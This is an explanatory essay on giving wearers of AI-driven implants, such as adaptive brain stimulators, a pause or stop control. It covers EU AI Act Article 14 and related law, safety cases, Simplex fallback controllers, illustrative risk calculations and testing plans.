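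The term "safe state" suits a device on the body because the safe state isn't always off. For a speech BCI, it could be silence, with a way to call for help still working. For an exoskeleton, it could be standing still with both feet on the ground. An adaptive stimulator that switched to a constant, recently checked current would also be in a safe state, but one that went straight to zero might not be.

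The article's stop button provision doesn't cover every device that acts by itself, and it seems certain to leave out some whose wearers could come to most harm. The Act defines AI by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and one of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start) excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A stimulator that compares a brain signal with two thresholds is probably not AI in this sense, and neither are many defibrillators. The boundary is unclear, though, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, includes expert systems and other symbolic AI in a list of system types.

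The article applies to a device that uses AI only if the device also counts as high-risk. A medical device does if the AI is itself a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Active implants need this assessment because EU device law puts them in its highest risk class. Powered hands are typically in the lowest class, which makers can mostly assess themselves, so the article may not apply to a hand that uses a trained model.

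The 2026 amendments could also lead to disputes over whether a speech implant's decoder is a safety component. Under the amendments, AI used only for user assistance, convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component, and a maker might describe its decoder that way. But a component does count if its failure would endanger health, and a person who can't call for help when the decoder fails is plainly in danger. The dispute would matter less if the decoder were itself a medical device, since the Act covers those separately.

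### Does "overseer" include the wearer?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention patients. It requires the maker to provide the system to the "deployer" in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it to do so. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A wearer at home is therefore not a deployer, though the hospital that programs the implant may be one. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

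This wording doesn't exclude patients, so a hospital could train a wearer and assign the oversight to her. But she couldn't insist on it, and the hospital could instead assign it to a nurse with a device programmer. The article also allows makers to build safeguards into the system, leave them for the deployer to carry out, or combine the two.

The best argument for giving wearers the control is that the article's first paragraph requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. Staff are there when a hospital's AI scanner is in use, but an implant is in use all night, when a nurse who answers the phone from nine to five can't effectively oversee it. Often only the wearer, or someone who lives with them, can oversee it then.

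A maker could argue that the measures only have to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so automatic fault detection and a clinic appointment are enough for an implant that rarely needs stopping. That argument seems weak for a device that can cause sudden pain or unwanted speech, but stronger for one that may impair the wearer's judgement. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the article doesn't yet apply to medical devices.

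### When it starts, and for which devices

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices were due to apply in August 2027. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Many implants will be exempt for longer, because the European Union's rules don't cover systems already on the market by that date unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a model went on sale, not when a particular patient received one. A company that first sold a speech implant in July 2028 could still sell the same design in 2035 without meeting Article 14, while a competitor that launched in September 2028 would have to comply from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but it isn't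 clear whether this would include an implant fitted by a public hospital.

The exemption may also affect updates. A company that replaces a fixed controller with a learned one has probably changed the design significantly, so it would have to meet the rules in full, but a company that makes a series of small changes could argue that none of them was significant.

### Two laws for one implant

Medical devices must satisfy both the AI Act and EU device law, and one assessment covers both. The amendments let the European Commission limit particular AI Act requirements, including Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. This shouldn't weaken the stop button requirement much if the Commission applies the test strictly, because device law seems to have no general requirement that a device can be halted in a safe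 state. It does require products for lay people to suit their skills and circumstances.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise device law and the AI Act's list of product laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes the aim as making device rules the primary framework for medical AI. The AI Act applies directly to products in Section A of the list, which include medical devices, while products in Section B mainly follow the law of their own sector. If medical devices moved to Section B, Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

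The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had already argued about this change during the 2026 amendments. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), written for a campaign against the change, warned that medical AI would keep its "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, wanted a single route to compliance. It reports that Parliament favoured the change but the Council's preference for parallel requirements prevailed. The industry now hopes the revision of device law will create a single route.

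Whether the campaigners are right depends on what device law would contain by then. The amendments did move machinery, which probably includes powered exoskeletons for factory work, to Section B, but in exchange they require the Commission to write the AI Act's relevant requirements into machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028. The plan for medical devices looks looser. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, the Commission would update the safety requirements in device law "taking into account" the AI Act. The Commission could do that and still leave out the stop button. The machinery approach would be much safer for wearers because it sets a deadline and requires the Commission to carry the requirements over.

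### Neurotechnology rules

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard of its kind. It covers products from design to disposal, according to Inside Privacy. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* adds that it urges governments to protect mental privacy and warns of products that can influence behaviour or foster dependency. Although Smedley (2025) says it "entered into force" on 12 November, the recommendation isn't legally binding, so a wearer can't go to court to enforce anything in it on consent or switching off. It may still matter if governments use it to write binding laws.

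Existing national laws deal mostly with data. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete brain data the company had collected from a former senator through a consumer headset. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, though both largely exempt medical records that federal health privacy rules cover.

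The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. A wearer can therefore stop a maker from collecting their brain recordings for research if the collection is based on consent. But a hospital may rely on another legal ground, such as providing care, in which case withdrawing consent doesn't stop it from using the data.

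These laws support stopping the device from sending data to someone else, but they don't give the wearer a way to stop the device itself.

### What a wearer could enforce

| Instrument | Who holds the control | What it must achieve | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA closed-loop guidance | The user, who may be a clinician, carer or patient | Safe takeover after a fault, and a known way out of automatic mode | No |
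| FDA guidance on implanted BCIs | Physician or patient, with a caretaker if needed | On and off functions that the maker describes | No |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | The user | A defined fallback mode after a fault | Not by itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whoever the deployer assigns | A halt in a safe state | Yes, for medical devices from August 2028 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Left to governments | Protection of rights throughout a product's life | No |
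| EU data protection law | The person the data describe | An end to data use that relies on consent | Yes |
| Law on consent to treatment | The patient, through a clinician | An end to unwanted treatment | Yes |

None of these laws or standards gives wearers an enforceable right to a control of their own. The right to refuse treatment comes closest, and it is much older than any rule about AI. The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights, lets patients in countries that have ratified it withdraw consent to a medical intervention at any time. But this only entitles them to have someone else stop the treatment. It doesn't oblige the manufacturer to put a pause button on the handset, and it is of little immediate use to someone whose device is hurting them outside clinic hours.

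Regulators enforce the duty that Article 14 places on makers. A wearer who thought a device broke the rule could complain to the authorities, who would decide what to do. A wearer who had been harmed could also seek compensation. Under a new EU directive covering products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, a product can be defective because it lacks the safety the law requires. A missing stop control could therefore count against the maker if Article 14 applied to the device and the lack of a control caused the injury.

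In the United States, only the federal government can enforce the federal law on medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a device blocks most state-law claims that its design was unsafe. Someone with an approved implant who argued in court that it should have had a pause button would therefore probably lose, even if the argument was good. The control has to be in the design when the FDA approves it, so the evidence the maker submits is especially important.

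## How could a maker show that giving the wearer this control is safe?

A maker that wants to add a pause button to an implant must convince a regulator that wearers will be at least as safe with the button as without it. Makers in many industries set out such reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the method to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire in 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire in 1988.

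### Claims, arguments and evidence

The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends that makers of infusion pumps submit a safety case with three elements. A claim is a statement about the device, such as "the pump stops within a second of the user pressing stop". Evidence is information that supports the claim, such as the results of 500 timed presses. The argument explains why that evidence is good enough. Results from healthy engineers pressing the button at a workbench, for example, would be weak evidence that the button works for someone whose hands shake.

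The maker divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each has its own evidence. The FDA also recommends a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that the maker's list of hazards is complete. The FDA's own list for pumps includes several hazards of stopping. A user may forget to restart a paused pump, misread its mode, or be unable to stop it because the keypad is broken. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't cover brain stimulators, but the method suits them just as well.

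AI developers have begun to use safety cases too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes comparative arguments among the types of argument a safety case can use. A pause button needs a comparative argument because a device without a pause button has risks too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim as unsupported until someone has refuted every defeater, or reason why the argument for it might fail. Any claim that rests on an unsupported claim is also unsupported. By that rule, one unanswered doubt about the fallback level would leave the whole case for a pause button unsupported.

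### Why critics distrust safety cases

People who set out to show that a device is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. According to Hawkins, this confirmation bias is one of Nancy Leveson's main criticisms of safety cases (*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, 2011). She also warns that makers may write the safety case only after finishing the design, when changes are expensive, or treat it as paperwork.

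All three problems can occur together. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, had a safety case that the official review called "virtually worthless as a safety tool". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* notes that the review blamed a "culture of paper safety". But the review concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft, so the crash is better evidence against bad safety cases than against the method.

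Leveson also cites much higher accident rates in some industries that use safety cases, such as offshore oil. Wilkinson calls this a bold statement in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The comparison is weak evidence, because oil platforms are dangerous whether or not they have safety cases.

Supporters accept that the bias is a real risk. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call this criticism credible, though they reject the idea that makers only ever write safety cases at the end. Hawkins proposes that developers look for challenges to their own argument at every step. In his insulin pump example, the developers list low glucose, high glucose and infection as hazards. When they challenge that list, they add allergic reactions, which experience with earlier pumps had revealed. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further and suggests writing a countercase, which argues that the main claim is false.

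This reply has merit, but developers can also dismiss a challenge too easily. In the same example, the developers reject the possibility that users might modify the pump, because they don't find it credible and their tests show the pump is tamper-proof. Yet some people with diabetes have modified commercial pumps to build their own automated systems. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for dismissing a doubt, so that reviewers can check them. Chris Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of this bias. Reviewers from outside the company are therefore still necessary, and for a pause button they should include wearers.

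### Six claims about a pause button

With an adaptive brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease, for example, the maker's main claim is that the total risk is acceptable if the wearer can revoke the device's autonomy, and no higher than if the wearer can't. This claim rests on six narrower ones.

| Claim | Main evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The implant receives the command | Timed trials with wearers at home | The handset is flat or out of reach |
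| The command works when the main software has failed | Tests with deliberate faults | The backup shares the part that failed |
| The resulting state is safe | A recent check of the fixed level | The disease has progressed since the check |
| False stops are rare and recoverable | Records from months of ordinary use | A short trial misses rare events |
| The wearer understands the state | Wearers explain what the device is doing | They think a pause turns off stimulation |
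| The control resists misuse | Testers try to use it without permission | A partner knows the passcode |

The maker needs to break each claim down further. The paused state is safe only if the fixed current controls the symptoms, the jump to it causes no harm, and the wearer stays safe for as long as the pause lasts. If the device varies the current between 2 and 4 milliamps and pauses at 3, the clinician should test the jump from both 2 and 4. A check at the clinic covers only an hour or two, so it is better evidence that a short pause is safe than that a month-long one is.

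A change that strengthens one claim may weaken another. A passcode makes misuse harder, but a wearer with a bad tremor may be unable to enter it. A confirmation step prevents some unintended stops, but it delays the wearer every time they do want to stop the system. The maker therefore has to test the finished design as a whole.

The countercase would be that wearers are safer without the pause button, because the fixed level may be out of date, people will press the button by mistake, and some will forget to turn adaptation back on. The maker needs to answer each point.

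### A simple controller behind a complex one

The pause has to work even when the adaptive software has frozen or is behaving wrongly. The Simplex architecture is a well-known design for this. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. It has a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers can check thoroughly, and a decision module that chooses between them. The module switches to the simple controller when the complex one might do something unsafe, and switches back when the system is safe and stable. Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, in which a trusted mechanism checks a controller's commands while the system is running and replaces or changes the unsafe ones.

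In a brain stimulator, the complex controller would be the algorithm that follows the brain signal. The simple controller would deliver a steady current at the level the clinician had checked. The decision module would switch to the simple controller if the brain signal disappeared, the current left its permitted range, the algorithm stopped sending its regular confirmation that it was running, or the wearer pressed pause.

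Part of this already exists in adaptive stimulators, which may return to continuous stimulation when interference spoils their recording of brain signals. Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for device makers, describe this fallback in *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*. The heart's electrical activity can interfere because it often overlaps in frequency with the brain signals, which are only about a millionth of a volt.

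The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still cope. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer save it. An insulin pump can get into a similar position when earlier doses are still acting. For the pump wearer in the earlier example, whose glucose falls by 2.5 mmol/L per unit, the preset rate can take over safely only if

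glucose − 2.5 × extra insulin still acting ≥ 3.9.

That wearer, at 9 mmol/L with 2.25 extra units of insulin still acting, would fail this test, so the decision module would hold back insulin before switching. Stimulation from a brain implant doesn't build up in the body as insulin does, so the implant can switch at any moment as long as the fixed level is right.

Simplex keeps a system safe only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly themselves, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. If they share a processor with the adaptive software, one crash can stop all three. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the simple controller and the decision module on separate hardware. *The System-Level Simplex Architecture* (2009) applies this version to a cardiac pacemaker and to a machine that balances a pendulum. The pendulum design withstood deliberate faults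 in its control software and operating system. The researchers did not report such tests on the pacemaker, so the evidence for the pacemaker is a comparison of designs.

The pause command also needs a separate route. If it arrives by radio and the main processor has to read it, it won't work when that processor freezes. A magnet sensor connected directly to the simple controller would avoid this. On the epilepsy implant, a magnet within an inch of the device suspends the therapy unless the clinician has disabled that function. On a stimulator for Parkinson's disease, it would be safer for the magnet to switch stimulation to the fixed level, so that a magnet in a winter coat would stop only the adaptation. The two controllers would still share the battery and the electrodes, so a safety case can't claim that they are completely independent.

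The decision module also needs a rule for switching back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return to the complex controller as soon as the danger has passed, from latched ones, which return only when a separate release condition is met. After a brief burst of interference, the stimulator could start adapting again once the signal had been clean for a few minutes. A pause set by the wearer should be latched until the wearer ends it or an agreed time limit runs out. Otherwise the device would cancel the command as soon as its readings looked normal.

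### Comparing three designs

A rough calculation shows which parts of the case matter most. Suppose 1,000 people wear the stimulator for a year, and count the times one of them comes to serious harm, such as a broken hip or an emergency admission. The figures are invented:

- Adaptation makes wearers unwell 200 times. If it continues until a clinician can help, 5% of these episodes lead to serious harm. If the wearer stops it promptly, 0.5% do.
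- Wearers with a control use it 500 times, in all 200 of these episodes and 300 times by mistake.
- A full stop leads to serious harm 1% of the time, and a pause 0.1% of the time.
- With a staged stop, which starts with a pause, wearers go on to a full stop one time in ten.

The expected numbers of serious harms are then

No wearer control: 200 × 0.05 = 10

Immediate full stop: 200 × 0.005 + 500 × 0.01 = 6

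Staged stop: 200 × 0.005 + 500 × 0.001 + 50 × 0.01 = 2

The staged stop comes out best, but different assumptions change the order.

| Assumption | No wearer control | Immediate full stop | Staged stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| A full stop causes harm 10.7% of the time | 10 | 54.5 | 6.9 |
| A pause causes harm 2% of the time | 10 | 6 | 11.5 |
| Continued adaptation causes harm 0.3% of the time, or 0.03% with a prompt stop | 0.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |

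The 10.7% comes from the Turkish study of withdrawal, which didn't cover stops that the wearer chooses and can reverse. The risk after a chosen stop is probably much lower, though nobody seems to have measured it. In this example, a full stop is safer than no control only if it causes serious harm less than 1.8% of the time.

The fixed level matters more for the staged stop. If a pause leads to serious harm more than 0.9% of the time, the staged stop is worse than an immediate full stop, and above 1.7% it is worse than giving the wearer no control. A maker with money for only one study should therefore study what happens after a pause.

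The last row is the strongest case against giving the wearer this control. If continued adaptation rarely causes serious harm, withholding the control gives the lowest total, because every mistaken use adds a little risk and there is little harm to prevent. Serious harm may be that rare with a well-adjusted stimulator. In ADAPT-PD, reprogramming dealt with nearly all the side effects, although participants could call on a research team. The maker would then have to reduce mistaken use, or show that the control prevents enough milder harm, such as weeks of unpleasant stimulation, to justify the higher total.

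Most stimulators have an OFF button, and a wearer who can't pause adaptation may use that instead. The realistic alternative to a staged stop is therefore often a full stop, which is worse in every row except the one where the pause is dangerous.

Numbers like these can help a maker decide what to test, but they can't prove the device is safe. NASA (2016) found little evidence that methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument give trustworthy results, and *Defeater Cards* warns that such figures can create an illusion of rigour. The maker should decide what level of risk is acceptable, and explain why, before seeing the results.

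### Testing the control

The people in the tests should resemble those who will wear the device. For this stimulator, they should include people with severe tremor, poor eyesight and mild memory problems, as well as the carers who help them. They should try the control at home, including at night and when their medication has worn off, because someone who can pause the device in a clinic may not manage it in those conditions.

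Distress is harder to test, because researchers can't ethically put someone through a withdrawal crisis. They can test people who are tired at the end of the day, or give people a distracting task and an unexpected alarm. In a clinic, with a doctor present, they can turn off the stimulation for a few minutes and ask the wearer to restart it once the tremor has returned. A wearer who fails this test needs a helper or a different control before going home with a device they can stop completely.

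After each pause, the researchers should ask the wearer what the device is doing now, what will make it adapt again and what they would do if symptoms got worse. According to Marks and colleagues, the technical standard for closed-loop controllers requires an interface that conveys the device's state in a way that fits the operator's understanding. The test should therefore cover the wearer's understanding as well as their button presses, because a wearer can press the right button and still wrongly think the stimulation is off.

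Engineers should test the pause's independence by deliberately causing faults, such as freezing the main processor, feeding it a false brain signal, cutting the radio link halfway through a command or letting the handset's battery run down. After each fault, they should check that the pause still works and that the current settles at the fixed level. They should also test faults in combination with alarms and other demands on the wearer's attention. Boeing failed to do this kind of combined testing with the 737 MAX.

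The FDA lists delays within a closed-loop system among the hazards a maker should consider. For a stop control, the maker should measure the delay from when the wearer decides to stop until the current changes, including the time spent finding the handset and waiting for it to connect. The maker should report the slowest times as well as the average. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting false alarms and successful recoveries alongside delay, because a system that keeps stopping unnecessarily hasn't solved the safety problem.

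The maker should separately test whether the wearer can restart the device after a short pause, a long pause, a full stop and the loss of the handset. Marks and colleagues note that designers have to decide when a device may return to automatic control and which target it should then use. After a month's pause, the old thresholds may no longer suit the wearer, so the device might need to adapt within a narrower range until the clinician has checked it.

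Even a good trial will leave some doubt about rare harms. If none of *n* pauses leads to serious harm, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is under the example's 1.7% limit would therefore take about 175 pauses without serious harm, and showing that it is no more than 0.1% would take about 3,000. A hundred wearers could reach 3,000 with 30 pauses each, although repeated pauses by one person provide less information than pauses by different people.

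The maker therefore has to keep checking after release. The FDA uses reports from devices already on the market to test the arguments in a pump's safety case. For a stimulator, the maker should count pauses, failed attempts, restarts, and falls or hospital admissions that follow a pause. The stimulator may not have enough memory to keep detailed records of these events. The epilepsy implant keeps hourly event counts for 28 days but time-stamped records for only a day or two. A stimulator with as little memory would have to copy the record of each pause to the handset to preserve the details until the next appointment.

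The maker should also decide beforehand what result would reopen the case. If the true rate of serious harm were 0.1%, the probability of five or more such harms in the first 1,000 pauses would be about 0.4%. Tu proposes a similar approach for implanted BCIs, in which certain events trigger steps to confirm what happened, find the cause and escalate the response. If five wearers broke bones after a pause, for example, the maker might tell all the others to have their fixed level checked.

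### Mistakes, crises and lost benefit

Some people will use the control by mistake. In the first calculation, the 300 mistaken uses account for 0.6 of the staged stop's 2 serious harms, and half of that 0.6 comes from the few wearers who go on to a full stop. Removing the control would prevent those 0.6 harms but cause many more, because nobody could stop the adaptation. It makes more sense to design the control so that a mistake leads to constant stimulation and the handset keeps showing that adaptation is off.

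A wearer in a crisis may press stop out of panic, confusion or despair. On a stimulator for Parkinson's disease, there is little reason to block the wearer from pausing adaptation, because the treatment continues. A full stop is more dangerous, and the device could respond by alerting someone the wearer chose beforehand. Removing the OFF button wouldn't give complete protection, because a person with a rechargeable implant can let the battery run flat, which takes longer to reverse than switching the device off. The figures for Parkinson's disease shouldn't be applied to a psychiatric implant, because even the constant setting used while adaptation is paused might be harmful, and the crisis might be part of the illness that the device treats.

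The remaining objection is that people will give up a useful therapy. Wearers who leave adaptation paused might lose an average of about 1.3 good hours a day, judging by the dual-threshold results in ADAPT-PD. But an off switch can make people more willing to use automation. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on F-16 fighter jets that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn, pulling the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers still ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and let pilots interrupt the system or turn it off.

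The off switch helped pilots to trust the system. But because pilots could turn it off, the system also had to avoid false activations. One pilot thought that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Although patients differ from pilots, a person deciding whether to have adaptive stimulation may feel much the same about a device that nobody else can pause for them at night.

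People who refuse adaptation because they can't pause it lose all of its benefit. If one person in 20 refused for this reason, the total loss of benefit would be about the same as if every wearer left adaptation paused 5% of the time. No trial seems to have counted such refusals, so makers should ask people who turn down the adaptive mode why.
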